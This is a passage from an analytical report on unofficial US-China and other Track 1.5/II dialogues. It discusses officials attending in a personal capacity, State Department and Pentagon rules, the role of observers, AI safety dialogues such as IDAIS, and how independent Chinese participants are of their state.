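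The negotiators held a series of official meetings on the sidelines. In the main sessions the North Koreans were relaxed and talkative, asking questions as well as answering them, but Cheung notes that they kept strictly to official positions. This is to be expected, because everyone present knows that a chief negotiator who speculates about inspections may be making an offer, whereas a mid-level diplomat is only thinking aloud.

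The Tokyo meeting did not restart the Six-Party Talks. North Korea tested missiles in July and its first nuclear device in October, and the official talks resumed only that December, after Chinese diplomacy. It would be unfair to blame NEACD for this, since the dispute was much bigger than the format. But using an unofficial dialogue as a place for official negotiators to meet while their own talks were stalled attracted senior officials and the press without producing a deal.

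A one-day workshop on North Korea's economy and energy supply was held alongside the main meeting. The subject was less contentious, and the specialists made more progress than the negotiators did. Staff of the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund discussed economic issues with North Korean representatives for the first time. The workshop led to a new unofficial dialogue on the North Korean economy, which Pyongyang approved.

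Officials still attend partly for the chance to meet their counterparts on the sidelines. At the 2024 meeting in Tokyo, Jung Pak, the senior State Department official for North Korea, met Liu Xiaoming, China's special representative for the Korean peninsula. According to IGCC's account, Pak raised North Korea's arms transfers to Russia and urged China to stop sending asylum seekers back. This exchange was Track I because Pak was stating American policy to a Chinese official, even though both were in Tokyo for an unofficial dialogue. The personal-capacity rule applies only in the main sessions, so officials who move between these and side meetings need to be clear about which they are in.

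### The State Department's rules

The State Department's *Review of official and personal capacity public communications* (2026) sets the rules for public statements by American diplomats. Staff call it 3 FAM 4170, after its number in the Foreign Affairs Manual, and it last changed on 2 September 2026. Employees speak in an official capacity when they speak as part of their job or represent the department in any way, and in a personal capacity when they speak as private individuals. Personal statements still need review if the subject is "of Departmental concern", which includes current foreign policy and anything likely to affect foreign relations. Talks with Chinese experts about AI would clearly qualify.

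| | Official capacity | Personal capacity, on a subject of departmental concern |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the event | The department must approve the appearance. | The employee's supervisor and public affairs officer review it first, then the Bureau of Global Public Affairs. |
| Purpose of the review | To check that the appearance serves the department and fits its policy | To catch protected information, prepare the department for any fallout and, in rare cases, consider a ban |
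| Content | Must be in keeping with US policy and may not promote a personal point of view | May differ from policy, but the employee may not claim to represent the government |
| Title | Allowed, to identify the speaker | Allowed only in a biographical text with a disclaimer, and without special prominence |
| Disclaimer | None needed | The employee must state that the views are personal and not necessarily the government's |

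The department allows eight working days to review notice of an appearance and five for remarks, talking points or notes. It allows fifteen for a paper that will be circulated, or twenty if the paper is highly specialized. The review can take longer if another agency has an interest in the subject, which is likely with AI. Employees who want to speak in a personal capacity may not commit themselves until they receive a written reply. A convener who invites an American diplomat two weeks ahead may therefore get an answer only days before the meeting, or not in time.

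Completing the review does not give an employee clearance. Under the manual, employees can still be disciplined for what they say, and they can lose their jobs if they skip a required review. But the department cannot ban a personal statement merely because it disagrees with it. The head of public affairs must first find that the harm to the department outweighs the employee's interest in speaking and the public's interest in hearing the statement, and must document the decision in a memo that the lawyers have cleared.

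It is less clear whether these rules apply to a closed seminar. They cover communications for "an audience that includes members of the public", which the manual does not define. Twenty scholars at a seminar might count, since they do not work for the government, even though they are hardly the general public. Taking part in a conference counts as an appearance. If an employee and the public affairs bureau disagree about whether something is public, the bureau decides, so it would be sensible for an official to ask it beforehand.

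A convener and a foreign ministry can also mean different things by "personal capacity". At NEACD the phrase refers to how listeners should treat an official's words, while in the State Department's manual it refers to whether the official is there as a private person or on the job. An older, blunter definition in the State Department's *Foreign Affairs Manual Volume 10* limited unofficial speaking to what happened outside government property, work hours or orders. A deputy assistant secretary who flies to Tokyo on duty to fill the foreign ministry's seat in a delegation is probably acting in an official capacity under the manual, even if invited in a personal one.

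If an American official attends on official duty, their remarks must fit US policy and may not promote a personal point of view, although the convener hopes to hear one. The manual allows some flexibility in unscripted panels and discussions, where it leaves speakers to find out the policy limits beforehand and stay within them. That is enough room to explain policy, and perhaps to ask hypothetical questions, but thinking aloud about what the policy ought to be is riskier. Conveners would do well to ask American officials which capacity their department has recorded, and to avoid pressing those on official duty for private opinions.

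Ethics rules for the whole federal executive branch also limit how employees use their titles. Employees who teach, speak or write privately may mention their post as one of several biographical details, with no more prominence than the others. They may not use a title in a way that suggests the government endorses the activity. In a dialogue, this affects name cards and participant lists, which people tend to overlook. A card that reads "Deputy Assistant Secretary of State" in large type weakens an official's claim to be attending as an individual.

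### The Pentagon's limits on think-tank events

Defence officials face tighter controls. In July 2025 the Department of Defense suspended all official participation in think-tank and research events until further notice (SOFX, *Pentagon Suspends Participation in Think Tank and Research Events*, 2025). It had pulled out of the Aspen Security Forum a week earlier. Its public affairs office was to vet every event so that the department did not lend "its name and credibility" to gatherings at odds with the administration's values (The Hill, *Pentagon halts participation in research, think tank events*). A disclaimer would not resolve this concern, because the department objected to its people being present at all.

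In a memo of 15 September 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth replaced the blanket suspension with a system of permissions. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that the department would favour hosts who behave professionally, even if they disagree with it, and events that reach broad audiences. The preference for broad audiences counts against a closed dialogue for twenty people. Some defence officials had avoided think tanks altogether while waiting for clear guidance, according to Harici's *Pentagon tightens rules for officials speaking at think tank events*, which retells a Politico report.

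A Marine Corps order (2025) shows what the memo means for one service. It covers any event hosted by a body outside the federal government that Marine Corps personnel attend in an official capacity, and it applies to "mere attendance" as well as speaking. A colonel needs approval from the first general or senior civilian executive up the chain of command, while a three-star general needs it from the director of the Marine Corps staff. The request must include the other participants, where known, and whether the Chatham House Rule applies. Military-to-military engagements are exempt, but it is unclear whether that exemption covers a university-run workshop with both officers and scholars, like NEACD's defence meetings.

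Senator Mike Rounds, who had spoken to the Pentagon's liaison, said in November 2026 that Pentagon staff still needed permission to take part in think-tank events in Canada, much as they had for the past year or more. Gillies (2026) reports in *US senator says Pentagon restrictions on Canada focus on think tanks* that Pentagon officials also remained barred from the Halifax International Security Forum, to which earlier administrations had sent defence secretaries. Hegseth had just signed a classified memo limiting service members' attendance at conferences and think-tank events with Canadians, according to *Pentagon moves to limit social activities with Canadian troops* (Slayton, 2026).

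If Pentagon staff need permission to sit on a panel with Canadians, who are American allies, organizers of talks with Chinese experts can't count on them attending. This is a loss for dialogues on military AI, because the American side might include a diplomat who knows the government's policy but nobody who knows how the armed forces would use the systems under discussion.

### Is it a fiction?

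A sceptic could fairly call attending in a personal capacity a pretence. Governments send officials because of the posts they hold, and IGCC's *What Era Are We In* lists several officials at the 2025 meeting in Singapore by name and title, including the chargé d'affaires of the Chinese embassy there. Haggard, who now chairs NEACD, writes that officials at Track 1.5 talks are only "nominally" unofficial. When State Department reviewers consider a personal statement, they weigh the risk that people will attribute it to the department despite the disclaimer.

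Officials attending in a personal capacity often still recite policy. At NEACD's 2012 meeting in Dalian, the North Koreans and Americans made arguments they could have made in public. The North Koreans justified their missile programme as self-defence, and the Americans replied that nuclear weapons were isolating North Korea.

The fiction that officials attend in a personal capacity can be useful if both sides keep to it. Similarly, in many countries, neither side in a legal dispute can use in court what the other said while trying to reach a settlement. Everyone knows whom each speaker represents, but people make offers more readily when those offers can't be used as admissions. No court enforces the personal-capacity arrangement, so it depends on the listeners. They are free to believe that an official's musings reflect the government's thinking and to report them to their own capital,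 but not to cite them as a promise at the next official meeting.

Officials who have used the convention seem to value it. Shirk used to tell the foreign ministry officials at NEACD that the dialogue could close once an official one existed. They objected that "this is so much better because the formal meetings are so constrained." Japan's foreign ministry made a similar point in its 2003 yearbook, contrasting the frank exchanges at NEACD with official talks, where governments tend to spend the whole time announcing their positions.

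This evidence comes mostly through the convener, which has an interest in the dialogue's reputation. Haggard's stronger point is that governments keep sending diplomats, who would be unlikely to take a 14-hour flight without good reason. But they may come for the side meetings. The record does support the modest claim that officials find it easier to explain themselves and answer questions when nobody can hold their governments to the answers. It is weaker evidence that they reveal anything new.

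The two sides also benefit unequally. An American who speaks freely to a North Korean who recites policy reveals more than he learns. The same could happen in AI talks if Chinese officials feel less able than Americans to depart from the official line, or if the Pentagon's rules make American officers more nervous than Chinese ones. A convener can limit the imbalance by asking both sides the same question and starting with a different delegation each time.

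### What breaks the convention

A leak does the most direct harm. Once a newspaper prints an official's remark, the government has to endorse it, disown it or refuse to comment, and the official can no longer rely on listeners to treat it as private. Although the remark may still not bind the state in theory, the ministry will spend a day answering questions about it and will know which official to blame. The 100 media organizations in Tokyo in 2006 were therefore a problem even if none of them obtained a private remark, because the participants knew they were there.

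An official's rank can undermine the claim to be attending in a personal capacity. Older State Department rules presumed that employees were acting privately unless something showed otherwise, and The Foreign Service Journal (2014) listed an employee's rank and connection to the subject among the things that could rebut that presumption. The current manual is stricter about ambassadors, who generally have no personal capacity when they discuss foreign policy concerning the country where they serve. The US ambassador in Beijing, for example, could not credibly join a dialogue on Chinese AI policy as a private individual. The most useful official for an AI dialogue is probably someone senior enough to know the policy but too junior to change it alone. Whoever leads the official AI talks should stay away or attend only the dinner.

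Listeners assume that someone approved every word of a prepared text, and they are often right, since American officials on duty must submit their talking points in advance. They will study the phrasing for signals and treat any departure from earlier statements as deliberate. An official who reads from a text is in effect making a government statement, even if it opens with a disclaimer. NEACD began with formal presentations and then took questions. A shorter meeting could circulate the statements beforehand and spend all its time on questions.

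## Officials as observers, hosts and part-time guests

A government can follow an unofficial meeting closely without any official joining the discussion. An embassy can send someone to take notes, a minister can open the meeting and then leave, or a ministry can meet the participants afterwards. Each arrangement benefits the government but makes certain remarks less likely.

| The official body... | What the government gains | What the other side sees | What participants may stop saying |
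| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sends a silent observer | A first-hand account, including the tone and the disagreements | A government interested enough to spend a day listening | Criticism of the observer's government, if they depend on it |
| Sends an embassy note-taker | A record that the ministry can consult years later | The same interest, plus someone writing | Anything that would look bad beside their name |
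| Gives an opening speech or dinner | A chance to set the theme and meet the guests | Public approval of the event | That the theme is the wrong one |
| Attends a closing session | The participants' conclusions, and a chance to question them | An official willing to listen for an hour or two | Little in the earlier discussion, but they may leave awkward points out of the presentation |
| Receives the visitors at a ministry | A private talk with foreigners, on its own ground | Access that the visitors can mention at home | Blunt criticism of the host, if they want another appointment |
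| Co-hosts the dialogue | A say over the theme, the guests and the publicity | A meeting with the government's backing, and perhaps its message | Disagreement with the host, especially if they are its own citizens |

### An official who only listens

An official who only observes can make the other people in the room more uncomfortable than one who joins the discussion in a personal capacity, even though observing sounds like less involvement. An official who speaks reveals something in return, and the others can judge from the replies how their remarks were received, whereas a silent official only gathers information. Observers are also not supposed to correct mistakes, even if an American misdescribes a Chinese regulation and the observer is the only person present who administers it.

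Participants often have the most to fear from their own government's observer. In the invented Geneva meeting on AI-enabled cyber incidents, suppose a Chinese diplomat sits behind the delegations. One of the Chinese engineers had planned to say that her company took four days to notice an intrusion, but she decides not to because the diplomat might tell the company's regulator. The Americans miss the most useful fact of the day without knowing it. An American who hopes to return to government would be just as careful in front of a State Department observer.

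Written notes make this worse because they last. The Chatham House Rule also binds an official who takes notes, but nobody outside the government sees the cable reporting the meeting, and another official may read it years later when deciding on a visa or a promotion. A convener can offer both embassies its own notes, with names left out, so that their officials don't need to take any, but it can't check whether they do so anyway.

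There is little published evidence on how much observers change a discussion. Peking University's *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on Healthcare* records seven observers at a meeting near Beijing in January 2018 and three at another in Virginia that November. The Virginia meeting had eight participants a side, so about one person in six was an observer. The university does not say who employed the observers, and some may not have been officials. Health insurance reform is also much easier to discuss in front of a government than AI-assisted hacking.

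### The International Department and the Asia Society

The clearest recent example of an official host is the International Department of the Chinese Communist Party's Central Committee, which runs a dialogue with the Asia Society, a non-profit based in New York. The department manages the party's relations with foreign political parties and other groups, and its head has the title of minister. Although the party directs the Chinese state, the department belongs to the party, so it can co-host an event with a private American body without turning the event into government-to-government talks.

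The series began online in October 2023. Cai reported in the South China Morning Post that more Chinese agencies were reaching out to American groups at the time. In January 2024 Liu Jianchao, then the department's head, led a delegation of party and government officials to a closed roundtable at the Asia Society's headquarters. *Urgent, key issues discussed in Dialogue* (Zhou, 2024) reports that the second numbered meeting took place in Beijing that June with some 30 people. The third was also held in Beijing, on 25 August 2026.

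Liu Haixing, the department's current head, gave the keynote speech at the third meeting. Its theme was "constructive strategic stability", the phrase Chinese accounts use for the relationship Xi and Trump agreed to build when they met in May. AI safety was one of the main topics, according to the Xinhua feature *中美1.5轨对话聚焦“建设性战略稳定”* (刘, 2026). An Asia Society fellow proposed that the two countries build guardrails and a common defence against the misuse of AI. Christopher Nixon Cox, a grandson of President Nixon, thought they could agree on preventing AI from harming children.

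These public remarks are very general. The closed discussion may have gone into more detail, but the format left little time for it. Eight hours split equally among about 40 participants would be twelve minutes each, and many speakers overran.

Probably no American official attended. Feng opens by mentioning government officials "from both countries", but later lists officials only for China and places the Americans in "strategic and business circles". China Daily's *Dialogue seeks tangible results in Sino-US ties* (2026) names four of the Americans: Cox, John Thornton of the Asia Society, and the current and former presidents of the US-China Business Council. It gives none of them a government post. The Asia Society does not seem to have published its own account of the August meeting. Its account of the New York roundtable, Asia Society (2024), describes the Chinese officials and mentions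 no American ones. Chinese state media would have had good reason to report a senior American official, so any US official who did attend was probably junior, such as an embassy note-taker. On this evidence, the meeting was Track 1.5 on the Chinese side and Track II on the American side.

### What an unequal table does

When only one government's officials attend, that government learns more than the other, and sooner. Chinese officials heard the Americans directly, while Washington had to rely on whatever the Americans passed on afterwards. The Xinhua feature openly reports a shared feeling at the meeting that influential American visitors help China understand current American concerns and carry China's message home.

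The Chinese scholars were also less free to be candid, because they were speaking in front of officials who may influence their careers, whereas the Americans could contradict Washington and each other. Americans who ask whether Beijing would accept limits on AI-enabled hacking may get an official's answer, while Chinese officials who ask the same about Washington get a well-informed guess.

The host can also describe what its guests said. The day before the dialogue, the American delegates met Wang Huning, a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, the party's highest body. Xinhua's *Wang Huning meets US delegates attending third China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue* (2026) reports that "the US side" agreed to act on the two leaders' consensus and guard against risks such as those from AI. Readers could take "the US side" to mean the US government, but it was a visiting delegation that could not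 commit the government to anything. The Americans may well have said roughly what Xinhua reported, but a delegation in this position should immediately publish its own short account and state that its members spoke for themselves. The Asia Society issued one the day after the New York roundtable.

The Americans can still benefit from talks in which the two sides are unequally represented. Private citizens rarely get to question a Chinese minister, let alone meet a member of the Standing Committee, and Washington keeps full deniability without giving anything up. When a government sends no officials, its disadvantage is also partly its own choice. In June 2013 a group of Pentagon and State Department officials joined the American delegation at two Track 1.5 dialogues in Beijing, one on avoiding crises and the other, with Japan, on reducing risks. USIP (2013), which led the delegation, listed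 them alongside a former national security adviser and a retired head of the US Navy. The Pentagon's current rules on think-tank events would make it hard for a convener to assemble a similar group of officials.

Meeting in a third country at least removes the host's advantage, though it cannot make both rivals send people of the same rank. In the same week as the Beijing dialogue, a Singaporean university institute brought together more than 40 people from Singapore, the United States and China. *RSIS 7th Trilateral Exchange 2026 Examines the Next Phase of US-China Relations* (2026), from Singapore's Ministry of Defence, describes them as senior defence officials, academics and industry experts, but does not specify which countries the officials came from.

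### Separate calls on ministries

Visitors can also keep serving officials out of the dialogue and meet them separately. In October 2025 former American and Chinese officials and experts held three days of off-the-record talks on security, including cybersecurity and Taiwan, in Guizhou, in south-west China. The Americans then went to Beijing, where they met Ma Zhaoxu, the executive vice foreign minister, a deputy head of the International Department and representatives of the Chinese army's Academy of Military Sciences. Their last meeting was with the US ambassador, David Perdue, according to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *NCUSCR Conducts U.S.-China Strategic Security Dialogue and Meetings with Senior Chinese Officials*.

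Delegations to unofficial talks routinely meet officials as well. The EastWest Institute's *11th U.S.-China High-Level Security Dialogue* describes an earlier delegation that spent a day in talks at a Chinese institute and also met Foreign Minister Wang Yi and officials from the International Department and the American embassy.

Conveners should hold the dialogue before the meetings with officials where they can. The Americans in Guizhou had already spent three days in argument when they met Ma, so they could compare what the Chinese experts had told them with the ministry's position. The Asia Society's delegation met him on 24 August 2026, the day before its dialogue, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Deputy Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Meets with Co-Chair of Board of Trustees* (2026). It saw Wang Huning on the same day. Guests who have just heard a Standing Committee member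 praise "strategic stability" will find it awkward to call the phrase empty the next morning.

It is also a good habit for visitors to end their trip at their own embassy. Their government then gets a first-hand account within days, which reduces the host government's lead in learning about the talks.

A weakness of ministry visits is that normally only one side of the dialogue goes. In Beijing in 2025, only the American participants attended the official meetings, so their Chinese counterparts were not there to correct the Americans' account of the discussion.

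Chinese visitors do not always get equivalent access to officials in the United States. In February 2026 a Chinese delegation with several former senior officials, including former ambassador Cui Tiankai, held a Track II dialogue in New York. Outside the dialogue they met former American political figures, think-tank representatives and business people, according to Tsinghua University. Meeting in New York rather than Washington may partly explain the difference, but a Chinese participant who has met no serving American official has less to report to a ministry at home.

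### The scientists' second day

At the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024, scientists spent the first day on technical research and possible regulation. They ended it with a statement proposing red lines, including a ban on AI systems that can copy or improve themselves autonomously, deceive their creators or help build weapons of mass destruction. On the second day they presented the proposal to senior Chinese officials and company chief executives.

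*Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), the organizers' account, reports that the officials were enthusiastic but does not name them or their ministries. Officials can express enthusiasm without committing to anything, and an outsider can't tell how much theirs mattered without knowing whether they came from a ministry that regulates AI.

The sequence still protected the scientists' work. They had agreed on the text before they met the officials, so nobody could bargain over the wording at that meeting. A scientist could also admit on the first day, without a regulator listening, that a laboratory's tests for deception were unreliable. The officials probably still had some influence, because the scientists knew they would present the text to them the next day and may have written it with them in mind. The organizers' Chinese partner, the Beijing Academy of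 AI, also has state backing.

The separation did not apply to every government. *AI Safety in China #13*, a newsletter from the Beijing AI safety organization Concordia AI, reports that UK government officials were among the 24 people who signed the statement. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, also signed. If the British officials took part in the discussions that led to the statement, the meeting was Track 1.5 on the British side while the Chinese officials were not due until the second day. Signing is also a bigger step than speaking in a personal capacity, because the signer's name is public.

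According to IDAIS, the scientists followed this order in Shanghai in July 2025, meeting senior Chinese officials after the technical discussions and presenting their statement. The organizers again seem to have left the officials unnamed. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* reported that Geoffrey Hinton also discussed AI safety with Chinese government officials in private meetings. A famous scientist can speak more frankly alone than on behalf of a group, but no colleague is there to tell the officials which of those opinions the rest of the group shares.

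A fifth dialogue has since taken place in London. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* describes three days of meetings and a statement urging states to recognize the common threat from AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse. It is unclear whether the scientists also met officials there.

Officials who attend only on a separate day hear the conclusions without the arguments behind them. Ten scientists may accept a red line while three of them doubt that anyone could enforce it, and a presentation that omits those doubts will make the proposal look more settled than it is. The presenters should report the main disagreement along with the agreement, without naming who disagreed.

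### Choosing an arrangement

Conveners often first try inviting equal numbers of observers from each side, which looks fair and gives both governments the same first-hand account. In practice, the rule lets the less interested government keep the other one out by sending no observers itself. Observers may also affect the two delegations differently. A Chinese scholar whose university has promised to monitor what delegates say will probably be more nervous about an observer from home than an American professor will. The healthcare dialogues evidently didn't follow the rule, since they had odd numbers of observers (seven and three).

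Announcing the observers' names lets participants decide what to say and whether to come. A participant who learns only during the meeting that someone in the room works for an embassy will not trust the convener again. Announcing names also discourages a ministry from sending an intelligence officer as a "researcher", though it can't prevent it. However, a ministry may refuse to send anyone if the name could reach the press. Conveners can address this by giving the names only to participants, a week ahead, which also fits the Chatham House Rule.

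Letting observers into only some sessions, much as the scientists did in Beijing, keeps the hardest discussion private and still gives officials a chance to ask questions. But observers can infer from the timetable which topics are sensitive. If the convener sends them out just before a session on attributing cyberattacks, they know to ask their own delegation about it that evening. Keeping them out of everything until a closing session reveals less.

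The last option is to have no observers and send both governments a joint summary. Both then read the same words, and nobody has to speak in front of an official. A joint summary can still include specific recommendations. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2026), which lists no observers, recommends that neither country conduct cyberattacks on the other's AI data centres. It also proposes a high-level dialogue among leading laboratories and safety experts on losing control of AI, shielded from "bilateral pressures". However, people named on a text will resist any line that could embarrass them at home, and drafting takes time from discussion. Officials also can't get answers to their questions from a summary. The healthcare dialogues had observers in the room and sent both governments an agreed text afterwards.

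For the hypothetical Geneva meeting, a closing session with officials would suit the subject best. The experts could talk alone for a day and a half, then spend the last two hours presenting their conclusions to one named official from each country's diplomatic mission. If only one mission accepts, the institute should cancel the session and send both missions the same summary.

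## Participants who inform a state without representing it

Many people at unofficial meetings hold no government post but talk often to people who do. Yao Yunzhu, for example, was a major general at the Chinese army's Academy of Military Sciences and regularly explained China's nuclear policy to foreigners. She retired in 2016. By 2020 she sat on the academic committee of the Tsinghua centre that runs the AI dialogue with Brookings, according to *Taking Stock* (Roberts 2020), a review of US-China nuclear talks. A closed meeting she attended in 2015 was Track 1.5, while one she attended in 2017 could be Track II, even though she presumably knew much the same things in both years and could call many of the same people.

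What retired officials know goes out of date, but some of them return to government and may, a few years later, negotiate for a state they could not commit to anything during unofficial talks. Allen and colleagues note that Mohammad Javad Zarif, Iran's foreign minister in 2013, had earlier taken part in unofficial talks with Americans. Puneet Talwar had also joined unofficial talks before playing a large part in the White House's official and secret talks with Iran.

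Scholars at state-run institutes can be closer to policy than a retired minister. *Track 1.5/2 Security Dialogues with China* (Wheeler, 2014) states that researchers at Yao's former academy wrote reports for China's military leadership and drafted speeches for senior officers. Other participants work at universities or think tanks and advise ministries when asked.

Regulators consult AI companies because the companies know what their systems can do, so one of their engineers may help a ministry with a rule and later discuss the same rule with foreigners. If the engineer says "we would accept that", "we" could mean the company, the industry or the country.

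### One remark, four meanings

Suppose a Chinese scholar says during a coffee break at the invented Geneva meeting on AI-enabled cyber incidents, "Beijing could live with a six-hour deadline for warnings." The scholar may be doing any of four things.

| The scholar is... | What lies behind the remark | What the Americans can fairly conclude |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Giving a private view | The scholar thinks six hours is reasonable and assumes the ministry would agree. | One well-informed person likes the idea. |
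| Describing official thinking | A ministry official said last month that six hours looked workable. | At least one official liked the idea a month ago. |
| Carrying a message | The ministry asked the scholar to mention six hours. | The ministry wants Washington to believe this, perhaps because it is true. |
| Collecting information | The ministry wants to know whether American companies could meet such a deadline, so the scholar mentions a number and watches the reaction. | Beijing is interested in the subject, but its position is still unknown. |

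A participant can do more than one of these at once. Allen and colleagues suggest that officials ask trusted participants to float an idea in a dialogue and report back, which combines carrying a message with collecting information.

Collecting information is not necessarily sinister. Wheeler examined what Americans can learn from unofficial talks about China's nuclear forces, as part of an assessment of China's nuclear weapons programme that Congress had ordered, and found that they learn a modest amount, slowly, over many meetings. Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former US officials had made a similar argument for the official AI talks, saying these would give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. A Chinese engineer who reads this has some reason to be careful about admitting a weakness to Americans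 at an unofficial meeting too.

### Why listeners often cannot tell

Speakers use the same words in all four cases and often have reasons to blur the difference. A messenger has to sound like a private person to preserve the government's deniability. A freelancer, who speaks only for themselves, may want to sound like a messenger because foreigners listen more closely to people with connections.

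Some speakers do not know whether they are passing on a government's idea. A scholar who came away from lunch with an official thinking that six hours was a good number can't be sure whether the official was chatting or planting the idea. Others know less than they appear to. Wheeler writes that China was reluctant to send its most knowledgeable and best-connected strategists to the nuclear talks. A scholar may therefore give an honest account of "official thinking" that reflects only the views of the one office willing to talk to them.

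Even writers who know the field well can attribute a person's ideas to that person's country. At unofficial talks in Hawaii in 2011, Linton Brooks, a former American arms control negotiator, presented some ideas for building trust, including that the United States should notify China before launching a new kind of long-range conventional weapon. Wheeler, a researcher at a Pentagon-funded institute, describes these ideas as unofficial but also writes that "the United States" gave them to the Chinese. A Chinese participant could easily have done the same and reported them to Beijing as an American offer.

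A participant can also describe the facts correctly and still mislead listeners about government policy. Chinese experts at the nuclear talks wanted the United States to pledge to accept "mutual vulnerability", meaning that each country could still hit the other with nuclear weapons after suffering a first strike. Santoro and Gromoll (2020) report in *On the Value of Nuclear Dialogue with China* that American participants, some of them very senior, readily called this an "objective fact". The Americans also explained that no president could say so to the public, Congress or allies such as Japan. A listener who passed on only the first statement would have misled Beijing about American policy. The Chinese participants heard both statements and still expected Washington to make the pledge eventually.

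### Are Chinese participants ever fully unofficial?

A good deal of evidence supports the claim that Chinese participants in unofficial talks are never independent of their government. Most of it comes from the nuclear talks that ran from 2004 to 2019, alternating between Beijing and Hawaii. Wheeler writes that all the Chinese institutions in such talks had some tie to national security organizations.

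The talks had two main Chinese partners. Military officers who had retired or were on leave set up one of them, the China Foundation for International and Strategic Studies, according to *US-China Strategic Nuclear Relations* (Cossa, Glosserman and Santoro, 2015). The other, the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association, is affiliated with the foreign ministry. When it opened in 2001, the state news agency called it China's first non-governmental organization for disarmament, but a vice-premier said at the ceremony that its job was to convey China's "principled stance and policy" to the outside world.

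The association still takes part in Track II. In January 2024 it met experts from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, at a state nuclear technology centre outside Beijing. The centre's deputy chief helped open the meeting, according to NTI (2024).

Chinese delegations also prepare together. Participants told Americans that they held coordination sessions before the nuclear talks. Wheeler treats official review of prepared remarks as normal practice, and Chinese scholars often need approval to attend or host a meeting. Yao Yunzhu, in a chapter of *Taking Stock*, credits the talks with improving "the quality of policy consultation to both governments", so the participants did advise officials.

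This does not prove that officials dictate what Chinese participants say. In the early years the Chinese arrived with stilted talking points, but from the late 2000s they regularly disagreed with each other in front of the Americans. Santoro and Gromoll estimate that it took three to five years of meeting the same people before the Chinese would mention, usually in side conversations, that Beijing was reviewing or debating a subject.

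In 2008 the Americans watched an argument about whether China should keep its promise never to use nuclear weapons first. They learned that a high-level review had considered keeping the promise, dropping it or attaching conditions. This was a sensitive matter for Chinese experts to discuss with foreigners, and they don't seem to have been just repeating the official line.

Wheeler is more cautious about what such arguments reveal. It is difficult, perhaps impossible, to tell how closely a disagreement in the talks matches the real debate in Beijing. The delegation may leave out the faction that matters most, or a speaker may exaggerate a minority view. A government could even stage a disagreement, although it would have to keep this up for ten years to mislead only a few dozen Americans.

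The best evidence that Chinese experts form their own views is that the Party ignored their advice. The Obama administration invited China to official talks on strategic stability, which Americans understood to mean reducing the incentives to start a nuclear war or an arms race. According to Roberts, the Chinese experts apparently all advised Beijing to accept, but the Party refused. One of them told the Americans that Beijing "was not listening to us". An American who took the experts' enthusiasm as a sign of official interest would have been seriously mistaken, even though the experts were sincere and well connected.

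Chinese scholars with state ties also disagree about AI, if more mildly. Concordia AI's newsletter collected their views around the Trump-Xi summit of May 2026 in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua thought a sweeping framework for cooperation was unrealistic and wanted to stick to narrow shared risks. Sun Chenghao, who works at the same Tsinghua centre, had a much longer list, including employment, climate change and public health. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University warned against letting a few technological powers run AI governance as a closed club, while an essay from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, which reportedly belongs to the Ministry of State Security, argued that only China and the United States could lead the world towards effective rules.

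The newsletter describes these opinions as separate from official policy but influential in the domestic debate. But they are all consistent with talking to Washington, a policy Beijing had just endorsed. A state-linked scholar publicly arguing that the new AI dialogue was a mistake would be stronger evidence of that separation.

Sometimes even an organization's official status is unclear. In July 2024 two prominent Tsinghua scientists, Andrew Yao and former Baidu president Zhang Ya-Qin, publicly urged China to set up an AI safety institute, according to ChinaTalk's *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?* By early 2025 China had the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of leading research institutions. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) credits the experts in its title, while *Chinese AI Safety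 Institute Counterparts*, from the American think tank IAPS, calls the network China's "official" counterpart to the British and American institutes.

Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit* instead describes CnAISDA as a loose network with no secretariat, and suggests that the government may not have decided on its approach to AI safety. All three descriptions could be accurate, because a government can let scholars set up a body before deciding how official it is. A foreigner who meets a member of CnAISDA should therefore ask whether the person is speaking for the network, their own institution or neither.

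On this evidence, Chinese participants are rarely independent of the state, but they are not simply its spokespeople. A participant's institutional tie is good evidence that the government will hear about a conversation, but much weaker evidence that the government dictated what the participant said.

### The same test for Americans

A Chinese analyst could make a similar case about the American participants. The Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency spent about $5 million on the nuclear talks over 15 years. State Department and Pentagon officials were consulted beforehand about the timing, the substance and "US messaging priorities", as Santoro and Gromoll put it. Roberts lists reinforcing American messages among the achievements of the talks, along with "floating a few trial balloons". In 2010 the US Naval Postgraduate School helped organize one of the conferences for the Pentagon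 agency. The conference report, Glosny and Twomey (2010), *U.S.-China Strategic Dialogue Phase V*, is legally a work of the US government.

The careers look similar too. Li Bin, who wrote a chapter of *Taking Stock*, once directed the arms control division of an institute in China's nuclear weapons establishment and later became a professor at Tsinghua. Brad Roberts, who edited the volume, was a US deputy assistant secretary of defence for nuclear policy and then ran a research centre at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. Both men wrote in a personal capacity. Li's career is no more reason to treat his opinions as semi-official than Roberts's is.

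The American participants are still freer than the Chinese. Americans at the talks often contradicted each other, and organizations critical of US nuclear policy, such as the Union of Concerned Scientists, run their own dialogues. If they annoy their governments, American conveners may lose grants and Chinese scholars may lose permission to travel.

Americans do face pressure from the public and politicians. When Wang Jisi, a leading Chinese scholar of US-China relations, visited the United States in October 2023, he noticed that nobody talked about improving relations. Someone at a think tank explained that people who did might be criticized or even attacked, according to Orange Wang's *Unofficial exchanges soared ahead of Xi-Biden meeting to smooth path for talks*. A Chinese listener could have mistaken this caution for a sign that Washington had given up on better relations.

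American assurances have met as much doubt as Chinese ones. US participants insisted for years that missile defence "is not pointed at China", but Chinese analysts widely dismissed this. The Americans also said that they were developing fast long-range conventional weapons because of North Korea. Then Congress ordered a study of whether US forces could strike tunnels in China, including with conventional weapons, and the Chinese took the order as proof that China was the target. The American participants may have been describing Pentagon thinking accurately, but they could not speak for Congress.

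### The White House floats an idea

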